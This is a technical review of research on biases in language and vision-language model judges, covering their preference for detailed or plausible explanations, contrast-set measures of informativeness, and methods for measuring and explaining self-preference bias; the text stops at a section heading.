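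The shorter critiques also covered less. Under the tighter limit, the share of Gemma-4-31B's critiques that mentioned lighting fell from 75.5% to 56.6%, and the share that mentioned mood fell from 66.5% to 41.1%. The judges may therefore have preferred the longer critiques for their content as much as for their length. They also did not favor longer critiques in every case. For the two smallest VLMs, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the shorter critiques slightly more often than the longer ones (15% vs. 11% and 16% vs. 12%), though with only 100 pairs for each model, these differences could be chance.

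The choice of judge mattered more than the length limit. GPT-4o preferred InternVL3-8B's longer critiques to the human ones in 81% of pairs, while Claude Opus 5 preferred them in 9% of the same pairs. The judges largely agreed on what the critiques contained but disagreed on its value. When Ghiasvand and colleagues had the four judges rate how similar in substance the two critiques in each pair were, the ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86.

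It isn't clear which judge was right, because nobody asked people which critique was more useful. The critiques give some reason to agree with the stricter judges. Human critics mentioned composition in 48% of critiques and most other aspects far less often, while the VLMs covered nearly every aspect regardless of what the photographer had asked. One photographer acknowledged that the butterfly in a picture was out of focus and asked for advice on the composition. A human critic suggested panning left so that the butterfly would face into the frame, while LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B began its list of improvements with the focus.

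### Correcting the answers before comparing them

Zou and colleagues also propose a remedy called BIRCH. The judge first checks both answers against the image, corrects what is wrong and removes what the image doesn't support. It then merges the corrected answers into a single reference text and compares each original answer with that text. In one example, an answer identifies an aircraft as a Boeing 747. The judge changes this to "a commercial airliner" and notes that the image can't confirm the aircraft model. The original answer now differs from the reference on a specific point, which the judge can find by comparing the two texts.

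The reference has to contain the details from both answers. When Zou and colleagues had the judge write its own answer and use that as the reference, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 31.8% on pairs where the more informative answer was the worse one. But it also began to reject true details because its own answer had left them out. Its accuracy on the other pairs fell from 85.3% to 80.7%, and its overall accuracy dropped slightly. Giving the judge a caption of the image made little difference for most models.

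With BIRCH, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 45.3% and 90.1% on the two groups, and from 66.5% to 75.8% overall. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B gained almost ten points overall. Weaker models gained less, probably because they are worse at finding the errors. In a timing test with LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, BIRCH increased the time per pair from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds.

Much of the bias remains, with GPT-4o's gap falling from 59.0 to 44.8 points. It still chose the more informative answer in more than half of the pairs where people preferred the other one. Sometimes the judge copies an error from an answer into the reference, as it did when one answer gave 5.2 million instead of the correct 5,200 million. In another failure, the reference was sound, but the judge still chose the more detailed answer, which never addressed the question.

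BIRCH would probably catch a made-up claim that the woodpecker has yellow feet if the trunk hides its feet. It wouldn't help with a detail that is true of the bird but played no part in the classifier's decision.

### How a plausible explanation lowers the bar

The two answers in Zou and colleagues' work differ in both content and detail. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the explanation with a benchmark called JUPE, which kept the image, question and answer the same and changed only the text that came with the answer. The judge rated the answer as definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct.

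The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and photographs that tend to provoke made-up details. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. Fourteen VLMs then judged each answer without an explanation and with several kinds of text. Three kinds were plausible: a plain justification of the answer, the step-by-step reasoning GPT-5.4 mini had written with it, and a deliberately persuasive argument. Two more were controls: a vacuous text that mentioned "key visual elements" in general terms and fitted any question, and a mismatched text taken from the reasoning for a different question of the same type.

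Each judge could accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. If the rates of these errors change, the judge may have become more or less likely to accept answers in general, or better or worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Cai and colleagues separated these two explanations using signal detection theory, a method from psychology.

The calculation starts from *W*, the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and *R*, the share of correct answers that it rejects. The function *z* converts each share to a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. The judge's ability to tell wrong answers from correct ones is *d′* = *z*(*W*) − *z*(*R*). Its acceptance threshold is *c* = ½[*z*(*W*) + *z*(*R*)], and a lower *c* means that it accepts answers more readily.

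Without explanations, Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 40.6% of wrong answers and 20.7% of correct ones, which gives a *d′* of 0.58 and a *c* of −0.53. With plain justifications it rejected only 17.7% and 4.8%, for a *d′* of 0.74 and a *c* of −1.30. Its threshold dropped sharply, while its ability to tell the answers apart rose a little. The averages over all 14 judges follow the same pattern:

| Text with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Change in threshold *c* | Change in discrimination *d′* |
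|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | – | – |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Vacuous text | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched text | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

All three kinds of plausible text made judges more willing to accept both correct and wrong answers. Changes in the judges' ability to tell the two apart were too small to distinguish from zero. Because the judges accepted more answers of both kinds, overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, so measuring accuracy alone would miss the effect.

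The persuasive arguments worked no better than plain justifications, so an ordinary explanation from an honest method could have the same effect. The controls suggest that judges respond to what the text says about the answer, not merely to the presence of text. Vacuous text made them slightly stricter. Mismatched text led them to reject more than half of the correct answers, while a good explanation can lead them to accept a wrong one.

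It is more reasonable for a judge to rely on an explanation when it can't answer the question itself, and on average these judges answered only 52.1% of the main questions correctly. Cai and colleagues therefore added 70 easy questions paired with deliberately wrong answers. The judges answered 93.2% of these questions correctly on their own. They rejected 83.7% of the wrong answers when shown no explanation, but only about 77% when shown a persuasive one. This drop was roughly half as large as on the main set, so question difficulty explains only part of the effect.

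On the main set, plausible explanations did not make two of the 14 judges accept more wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and between 63.5% and 67.7% with a plausible one. Its threshold shifted by about the same amount with vacuous text, so the content of the explanation seems to have made little difference. GPT-5.6 Luna rejected 28.1% of wrong answers without an explanation and between 34.4% and 39.3% with a plausible one. But it also improved with vacuous text, still accepted most wrong answers, and was swayed by plausible explanations on a separate set of questions about objects in photographs. With plausible explanations, the rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 4 to 13 percentage points for the other four commercial models and by about 20 points for the eight open models.

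On that separate set, Cai and colleagues also tried marking the picture. Twelve judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation, 57.5% with a plain justification, and 50.3% when a red box also marked the object that the answer named. The box added no evidence that the answer was right. A heatmap over a photograph might have a similar effect, though nobody has tested this.

Adding a sentence to the prompt helped some judges reject wrong answers. Cai and colleagues tested five such additions on ten judges that were reading persuasive explanations. The most effective told the judge to be conservative about accepting an answer, which increased the rejection of wrong answers by 25% relative to the original prompt. The next best told the judge to work out its own answer first, which increased rejection by 13%. The instruction to be conservative raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate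 by 22.7 percentage points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1.0, so researchers would have to test it on the particular judge they use.

JUPE judges accept or reject a single answer, while a win rate comes from judges choosing between two explanations. If both explanations support the same label equally well, a lower threshold for accepting an answer favours neither. A lower threshold could matter when a fluent paragraph competes with a short list of concepts, because the paragraph gives more support for the label. The danger is greatest when the classifier was wrong. A paragraph about the red crown of a red-bellied woodpecker could persuade a judge that "Red-headed Woodpecker" was the right label, and the judge might then prefer the paragraph to a list that made the mistake easier to see.

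### Informative compared with what?

So far, "informative" has meant more detailed. *When More Words Say Less* (Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss) uses a stricter definition from linguistics. A description is informative to the extent that it fits its own image better than it fits other images, called the contrast set. "An albacore" is more informative than "a fish" because it fits fewer pictures, although each names one thing.

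The test used 5,000 everyday photographs, each with a short description written by a person. GPT-4o-mini wrote two longer versions of each description. The verbose version said the same thing in more words. For example, it described three girls playing a video game as "engaged in the activity of playing" one. The composite version added details from four other people's descriptions of the same photograph.

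Thirty people then chose between pairs of descriptions, using only photographs whose verbose and composite versions were about equally long. They clearly preferred the composite version to both others, but had no significant preference between the original and the verbose version. So people do reward added detail, but not added words alone.

To measure informativeness without asking people, Kapur and colleagues used CLIPScore, which rates how well a text matches an image. They scored each description against its own photograph and the other 4,999, then ranked the photographs by score. A description counted as more informative the higher its own photograph ranked. Composite descriptions did best of the three versions. Longer composite descriptions tended to be less informative, but the correlation was tiny.

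An invented example with the woodpecker shows how this test can reverse a judge's verdict. The contrast set is nine photographs of downy woodpeckers on tree trunks. Five show males, which have a small red patch at the back of the head, and four show females, which have none. One method explains the label "Red-headed Woodpecker" with eight concepts: a bird, a chisel-shaped bill, black and white feathers, red on the head, a stiff tail, a tree trunk, rough bark and a green background. The other gives two: a head that is red all over and a large white patch on the wing. All ten concepts are true of the photograph being explained. For simplicity, a photograph's score is the number of listed concepts that fit it.

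| Photograph | Long list: concepts that fit | Short list: concepts that fit |
|---|---|---|
| The red-headed woodpecker | 8 of 8 | 2 of 2 |
| Each of five male downy woodpeckers | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 |
| Each of four female downy woodpeckers | 7 of 8 | 0 of 2 |

A judge that sees only the photograph of the red-headed woodpecker and must pick the more informative list of visual concepts will probably choose the one with eight true details over the one with two. On the contrast-set test, however, the long list fits six photographs equally well, including the correct one, while the short list fits only the correct one. A person who wanted to know why the bird is a red-headed woodpecker and not a downy woodpecker would learn more from the short list.

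The result depends on the contrast set. If the other nine photographs showed dogs, cars and lamps, either list would be enough to identify the woodpecker, and the test would show no difference between them. Kapur and colleagues note that their own measure also becomes more sensitive to details about birds when the set contains many birds. A researcher who wants to test explanations of bird species would therefore need a set of similar species and have to say how they chose it.

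The test doesn't penalise length either. If the first method added the red head and the white wing patch to its eight concepts, all ten would fit the red-headed woodpecker and at most eight would fit any other bird. The long list would then do as well as the short one, even though a reader would have to find the two useful concepts among eight that apply to almost any woodpecker. Kapur and colleagues acknowledge that a description can single out its image perfectly and still be unreadable.

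## Measuring self-preference in a judge

Unlike a preference for detail, which can help any explainer whose text looks detailed, self-preference helps only the judge's own model. It is hard to measure because a judge that picks its own text may be right. Suppose a VLM compares its own paragraphs about 100 bird photographs with another VLM's and chooses its own 70 times. That result could come from a bias towards its own writing or from its paragraphs being better.

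*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of text models, gives an example of a model undervaluing its own answers when judged against three other models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, 2.2 points below the 54.5% that the three models, judging together, gave them. A comparison with Llama's judgment alone would have wrongly suggested that Qwen slightly favoured itself, because Llama gave Qwen's answers only 50.0%.

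Measuring self-preference requires a separate estimate of how good the judged texts are. Researchers have based this estimate on outside judges, questions with known answers, or scores from the other models in a study.

### Outside judges

Chen and colleagues treat a judge's score for an answer as the answer's true quality plus the judge's bias. Let *δ* be the difference in quality between the judge's own answer and the other one, and *b* the judge's bias towards its own. The judge picks its own answer with probability *σ*(*δ* + *b*), where *σ* is an S-shaped function that turns a difference into a probability: 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 73%. An unbiased judge would pick it with probability *σ*(*δ*). The *DBG score* is the average difference between the two over all questions:

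DBG = average of [*σ*(*δ* + *b*) − *σ*(*δ*)]

In practice, self-preference is the win rate that a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that "gold" judges give them. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as gold judges. The method assumes that these judges have no bias towards either answer, or that their biases cancel out. That assumption is weaker for Gemma-2-9B, one of the models tested, because Google makes both Gemma and Gemini.

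They also compared the gold judges with people on 100 pairs of answers. The two agreed on only 74, but their win rates were close, at 66% and 63%, because most disagreements cancelled out. The gold verdicts are therefore more reliable for estimating an average win rate than for deciding a particular pair. Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. *Play Favorites* (2025) criticises an earlier statistical method for assuming that people and language models distribute their ratings in the same way, which is not always true.

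When Qwen2.5 models judged their own answers against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's, the DBG score was 41.7 percentage points for the model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 for the one with 14 billion. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but a small model may also score high because it judges poorly. If the gold judges gave a model's answers 5% of the wins and the model picked winners by coin toss, it would give its own answers about 50% and have a DBG score of about 45 without any self-preference.

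The quality gap also affects the score when the judge is competent. A bias of *b* = 1 adds 23 points to the judge's win rate if the two answers are equally good, but only 3 points if its own answer is already far better (*δ* = 3).

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoid this problem by using only pairs of about equal quality. Twenty text models answered 100 prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were at most 0.25 apart. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, with every pair in both orders. The measure is

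*β* = *ρ* − *ρ*₀

where *ρ* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both orders. The baseline *ρ*₀ comes from pairs of answers by two other models. One of the two is designated as the target, and *ρ*₀ is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the target in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest result, 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229, which means that it tended to prefer other models' answers to its own. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly disfavoured them.

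The paired answers may not be as close in quality as their scores are. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, about twice the gap that Yang and colleagues allow between "equal" answers. On a deliberately difficult sample, human experts agreed with the sorting into equal and unequal pairs 79.8% of the time.

Subtracting the baseline also does not remove a judge's general preference for a style, such as numbered lists, although Yang and colleagues intend it to. The choice of target is arbitrary, so a preference for lists raises *ρ*₀ when the target has a list and lowers it when the other answer does. These effects cancel out, so a judge that prefers lists and also writes them will still get a high *β*.

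Sixteen of the 100 prompts asked for an explanation. On these, seven of the 20 models showed a significant bias towards their own text, with a mean of 0.25, compared with 0.17 for text generation and 0.21 for requests for information. The 0.25 mean doesn't show that explanations are especially prone to self-preference, because it leaves out the other 13 models, most of which underrated their own explanations. Averaged over all 20, the bias on explanation prompts is about 0.03. The values for single models are also uncertain. For the most biased one, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, one table in the paper gives 0.47 and another gives 0.54.

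### Cases where the judge's own answer is wrong

If a question has a known answer, researchers can look only at pairs in which the judge got it wrong and the other model got it right. Better quality can't then explain why the judge prefers its own answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) calls this *harmful self-preference*. In essence, the measure is a share:

harmful self-preference = pairs in which the judge picks its own wrong answer ÷ all pairs in which its own answer is wrong and the other is right

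When more accurate models got an answer wrong, they were more likely than less accurate models to prefer it to the correct answer. Having the judge reason longer before its verdict reduced this tendency.

The measure assumes that a judge picks its own wrong answer because the answer is its own. But a strong model gets mainly the hard questions wrong, and these are probably also the questions on which it finds it hardest to judge anyone's answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds a control for this, which is how often the same judge prefers another model's wrong answer to a correct one:

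self-preference = share of its own wrong answers that the judge picks − share of another model's wrong answers that it picks

For example, a judge might pick its own wrong answer in 60 of 100 pairs. If it also picks another model's wrong answer in 55 of 100 comparable pairs, self-preference could account for only 5 percentage points. The other 55 come from failing to identify the right answer.

When the control was applied to reproductions of four well-known studies, with 16 models and nine datasets, half of the results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

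This approach is of limited use for explanations. A researcher could collect pairs in which the judge's own paragraph says the woodpecker has yellow feet, even though the trunk hides them, and test whether the judge still prefers that paragraph to an accurate one. But there is no answer key for whether a red head is a better reason for the label than a white wing patch, and most differences between explanations are of this kind.

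### Every model scores every model

Researchers can also have a group of models score one another, which requires no answer key or gold judges. The scores form a table with a row for each writer and a column for each judge. In the invented table below, three models write explanations and score them from 0 to 100.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Writer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text by A | 86 | 70 | 60 | 72 |
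| Text by B | 70 | 66 | 50 | 62 |
| Text by C | 60 | 50 | 46 | 52 |
| Judge's average | 72 | 62 | 52 | 62 |

Model A writes the best explanations and is the most generous judge, while Model C writes the worst and is the strictest. Each judge adds exactly 6 points to the score of its own text. Comparing scores within each column doesn't reveal this, because A scores itself 21 points above the average it gives the other two, while C scores itself 9 points below.

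To remove the effects of good writing and generous judging, subtract the writer's average and the judge's average from each score, then add back the overall average:

residual = score − writer's average − judge's average + overall average

For A's score of its own text, this gives 86 − 72 − 72 + 62 = 4. B and C also get 4 for their own texts, and every other cell gets −2. The difference between 4 and −2 is the 6 points that each judge added to its own score. The residual of 4 is smaller than 6 because the extra points also raise the averages that the formula subtracts. This matters less in a bigger table. With eleven models that all favour themselves equally, the residual would be 91% of the bias.

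The method assumes that the other judges' scores are a fair guide to a writer's quality. If several judges favour a writer because they are related to it, its average goes up and its self-preference looks smaller. The residual also doesn't show why a judge favours its own text, which could be because it recognises the text or favours the style.

### Philautia-Eval

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) used such a table to measure self-preference in VLMs, with a method called Philautia-Eval, after the Greek word for self-love. Twelve VLMs each wrote a one-sentence caption for the same 4,500 photographs, for a total of 54,000 captions. All 12 then scored every caption twice, once with human-written reference captions and once without, which gave 1,296,000 scores.

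The judges gave each caption a score from 0 to 100, which Koyama and colleagues rescaled to 0 to 1. They were instructed to reward captions that describe the important parts of the image and to penalise redundant or excess information. Averaging the scores over the photographs produced a 12 × 12 table for each setting.

The judges' raw averages are not comparable. With references, DeepSeek-VL2 gave an average score of 0.819 and Molmo-7B-D gave 0.490, and judges also differed in how widely they spread their scores. Koyama and colleagues therefore put the judges on the same scale by subtracting the mean of each judge's column and dividing by its standard deviation. They then standardised each caption-writing model's row in the same way, to remove the advantage of models that write better captions. A model's self-preference score is the number on the diagonal, where it judges its own captions.

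In the invented table, judge A's column has a mean of 72 and a standard deviation of 10.7, so the 86 it gave its own text becomes (86 − 72) ÷ 10.7 = 1.307. The same step turns the scores that B and C gave this text into 0.926 and 1.359. These three numbers have a mean of 1.197 and a standard deviation of 0.193, so A's self-preference score is (1.307 − 1.197) ÷ 0.193 = 0.57. The same calculation gives 1.39 for B and 1.01 for C. All three judges added 6 points to their own text, but their self-preference scores differ because the last step divides by how much the judges disagree about each writer.

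Koyama and colleagues report these scores for 11 of the judges in both settings. The twelfth, Phi-3.5-Vision, scored 1.26 without references and also had a positive score with them.

| Judge | Without reference captions | With reference captions |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.03 | 3.02 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.84 | 2.64 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.83 | 1.19 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.26 | 2.36 |
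| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.10 | 1.37 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B | 1.09 | 2.16 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.55 |
| Eagle2-9B | 1.05 | 1.52 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 0.86 | 2.62 |

GPT-4o's 1.08 means that, once all judges are on the same scale, it rated its own captions 1.08 standard deviations above the 12 judges' average rating of them. With 12 judges, the score can't exceed about 3.3, which a model would reach if the other 11 judges agreed exactly and it alone rated its captions higher. InternVL2.5-8B's 3.03 is close to this limit, so it was almost the only judge to rate its captions so highly. But because the scores are in standard deviations, not points on the scale from 0 to 100, it did not necessarily give itself three times as many extra points as GPT-4o did.

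One unusual judge can change another model's self-preference score. With references, LLaVA-1.5-13B rated Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions so low that it increased the spread of the whole row, and Qwen scored only 0.49. When Koyama and colleagues left LLaVA-1.5 out, Qwen's score rose to 0.93, although its own ratings hadn't changed.

The signs of the scores are stronger evidence of self-preference than their sizes. All 12 scores were positive in both settings. If each judge were equally likely to rate its own captions higher or lower than the other judges did, the probability of all 12 being positive in a single setting would be 1 in 4,096. This calculation assumes the signs are independent, which is not quite true, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

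Some examples also show judges overlooking their own errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a caption that mistook pieces of wood for beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the photograph. Most judges scored this caption below their average, but Gemini gave it a perfect 1.000. Koyama and colleagues also found that some related models favour one another, and they propose Pomms, a combination of several judges, to reduce both kinds of bias.

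### Marking against a known answer

Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, calculated the residual described in the invented example for 11 open-weight VLMs. They mainly studied whether VLMs can answer questions about an image that arrives in pieces. The models produced 158,400 conversations, and each model marked the final answer in every conversation against a reference answer, giving about 1.74 million verdicts.

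Every model favoured itself, by 2.6 percentage points on average. Ministral-3-8B did so least, by 0.5 points, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the smallest and weakest model, did so most, by 12.9. The other ten models averaged about 1.6. Perhaps a weak model accepts the same mistakes when judging that it made when writing, even when it is given the reference answer. When the models saw the whole image and the complete question, Qwen2.5-VL-3B was only 5.5 points behind the next-weakest model, so a lift of 12.9 points could change their order if each judged its own work.

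For most models, the choice of judge mattered far more than self-preference did. The strictest judge accepted 40.4% of answers and the most lenient accepted 72.0%. Teja and colleagues therefore used the majority verdict of all 11 judges, which matched people's verdicts on 96.0% of 400 conversations, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge.

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, found an even smaller effect with three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A model translated an English sentence into another language and back, and the judges rated from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning had survived. For most sentences, the judges also received a statement of the meaning that had to be preserved. Burkert and colleagues compared each judge's score with the average of the other two judges' scores for the same translation.

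Judges favoured models from their own maker by 0.025 points, and their own exact model by 0.035. With so many ratings, even these differences were statistically significant. The effect came mainly from the Google judge, and the other two showed little or none. When the three judges' scores were averaged, a maker's own models gained only about 0.01 points.

### Why the sizes differ

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) shows how much measured self-preference can depend on whether ranks or raw scores are compared. Eight language models judged medical answers, including their own, and all eight ranked their own answers closer to first than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. In raw scores, however, one judge, called Terra, had the most negative bias of the eight, at −0.75 points for its own answers, even though it ranked them above 93.7% of their competitors. Both results are possible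 because a strict judge can give its own answer a low score and still score the other answers lower.

The studies also use different units, so their results cannot go on a single scale:

| Study | What the models judged | Result | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Answers to instructions | 2.1 and 41.7 for a larger and a smaller Qwen2.5 | Percentage points of win rate |
| Yang and colleagues | Answers of about equal quality | −0.229 to 0.307 | Difference between two shares of pairs |
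| Koyama and colleagues | One-sentence captions, no references | 0.86 to 3.03 | Standard deviations among judges |
| Teja and colleagues | Answers to questions about images | 0.5 to 12.9 | Percentage points of answers accepted |
| Burkert and colleagues | Translations | 0.035 for the judge's own model | Points on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| *The Judge Is Not Impartial* | Medical answers | 1.22 | Places in a ranking |

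The task also affects self-preference. Judges in the two studies with the smallest effects, apart from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, had a fixed answer or meaning to compare the text with, so their judgments depended less on taste. Yang and colleagues' judges had no such reference and only had to choose the better of two similar answers.

Koyama and colleagues' results fit this explanation less neatly. Adding reference captions lowered the self-preference score of four of the 11 judges in the table, raised it for six and left InternVL2.5-8B's almost unchanged. GPT-4o's score fell from 1.08 to 0.55, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 1.84 to 2.64. This may be partly because the score is measured in standard deviations. If references make the other judges agree more closely, the standard deviation shrinks, and a judge's score can rise even if it gives its own captions fewer extra points than it did without references.

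The measured size of self-preference also depends on whether the judge scores explanations or chooses between them. If a VLM adds one point out of 100 to its own explanations, their average score rises by only one point. In pairwise comparisons, the same point decides every pair that would otherwise be a tie, so it can shift the win rate by many percentage points when the explanations are closely matched.

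### What nobody seems to have measured

These studies cover captions, answers, translations and explanations written in reply to text prompts. A limited search found no study that measures self-preference on explanations of an image model's decisions.

Koyama and colleagues' captions are the closest match to explanations, since a VLM wrote them about a photograph and another VLM judged them. But a one-sentence caption leaves less room for a recognisable style than a paragraph on why a bird is a red-headed woodpecker. The caption judges also had instructions to penalise excess information, while the MM-CBM judges had to choose the description with more informative concepts. Self-preference could therefore be larger or smaller on explanations than on captions.

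These measurements also don't include the two judges in the MM-CBM study. Koyama and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-13B, a larger version of one judge, but no version of the other, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision.

A direct test would have several VLMs explain the same classifier's labels and score all the explanations, including their own. Two VLMs alone would not be enough. In a table with two writers and two judges, the residuals for the judges' own texts are always equal, so the table can't show which judge is biased. Adding the CBM's explanations as a third row would help, because neither VLM wrote them. If LLaVA scored the CBM's explanations 5 points higher than Llama did, but its own 12 points higher than Llama did, the extra 7 points would estimate LLaVA's self-preference. This would work only if neither judge particularly favored lists of concepts and Llama had no bias for or against LLaVA's text.

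## Why judges favour their own text and that of related models

A judge may rate its own text too highly because it recognises the text as its own, or because it favours any text that resembles what it would have written. Hiding authorship helps only in the first case. In the second, the judge will also favour text from other models that learned to write as it does.

### Recognising its own text

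Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, they asked the model which summary was better and which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time without any training for the task.

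Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries. With 500 training examples, both models passed 90% accuracy. Their self-preference rose roughly linearly with their accuracy.

Any fine-tuning might have had this effect, so the researchers also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. These models fell on the same line. Models might also recognise their summaries because the summaries are better, but judges did not prefer the fine-tuned models' summaries to the original models' (0.46 on average, where 0.5 means no preference). Finally, the researchers told the judges who had written each summary, but swapped the names. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 followed the false names on one of the two news collections. On the other, and for Llama 2 on both, the names made no clear difference.

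Panickssery and colleagues say that this supports the causal claim without fully validating it. They had no human ratings of the summaries, so the models may sometimes have preferred their own because they were better. Fine-tuning also made the models more confident in their pairwise answers, which alone could have raised both the self-recognition and self-preference scores, since both are computed from confidence. Models that are better at recognising their own text also favour it more, but this doesn't prove that a model favours a particular summary because it recognised it.

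### Changing two words

One way to test this is to disguise the text and see whether the preference goes away. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) had language models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and give a reason for each answer. They focused on pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Across about 6,700 such judgments, the correlation between a judge identifying an answer as its own and wrongly preferring it was 0.63.

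That correlation could also arise without any bias towards the judge's own text. If a judge would still give the same wrong answer, it will call that answer correct and probably also guess that it wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* controls for how often a judge picks another model's wrong answer, but the correlation does not include this control.

To disguise the judge's answer, Mahbub and Feng had another model replace two words in its reason with synonyms. Thirty human annotators compared 500 originals with their altered versions and found no difference in quality. The exact figures for four of the judges are below:

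| Judge | Rejects its own wrong answer: original | With synonyms | Identifies its own answer: original | With synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Replacing two words with synonyms made the judges 3 to 7 points more likely to reject their own wrong answer, which is a lot for so small a change. But most of the problem remained, and three of the four judges still chose the wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. The results in the table fit the recognition hypothesis only loosely, because Mistral-Small-24B improved the most even though it rarely identified its own answers.

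Better evidence comes from judges that had written neither answer in the pair. Their preferences changed much less when they saw the same altered answers, so the synonyms did not work mainly by making the answer worse. The synonyms can also lower accuracy when the judge is right to prefer its own answer. With those cases included, accuracy rose for six of nine judges, by up to 5.4 points, and fell for three, by up to 2.8.

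Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase the other model's answer. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose, and so did self-recognition. With both answers in the same style, the judge seems to have picked the one whose content it agreed with. Mahbub and Feng call this *shared belief* and conclude that no rewording can remove it, since a judge has to rely on some view of what is correct.

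They also put style and belief in conflict by swapping the reasons, so that the judge's own reason appeared with the other model's correct option and the other model's reason appeared with the judge's wrong one. After the swap, the three larger models chose the correct option more often, apparently because it came with their own writing. The two smaller models chose it less often.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed style another way by having models judge selections, which carry no personal wording. Self-preference was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judge. But a judge's score for the same item changed when the judge was told that the item was its own or another's. An indication of authorship may therefore be enough to change a judge's score, even if it is false.

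### Familiar text

A language model writes by choosing likely continuations, so its own text is usually text that it finds easy to predict. Researchers measure this with *perplexity*, calculated from the probability that the model gives to each token (a word or part of a word):

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

If a model gives every token a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2. At 25% it is 4. Low perplexity means familiar text.

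In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found that language models rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did, whether or not the models had written it. They suggested that judges prefer familiar text in general, and favour their own because it is the most familiar to them.

If familiarity alone explained self-preference, a judge would treat its own text and equally familiar text by others alike. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this with nine open-weight judges in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. For each judge, they examined the quarter of texts with the lowest perplexity, meaning the most familiar, and measured self-preference as a ratio in which 1 means none. The ratio was still 1.48 on programming tasks, but only 1.03 on health questions. Self-preference differed more clearly with recognition.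 The ratio was 1.88 for programs that the judge identified as its own and lower for those that it didn't. However, familiarity still varies within a quarter of the texts, and the judge's own text may have been the most familiar in that group.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examines judges that compare answers in different languages. The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. The judge also favoured English over Chinese when the difference in perplexity was held constant. Familiarity, as measured by perplexity, therefore seems to influence verdicts but explain them only in part.

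### Models trained on a judge's output

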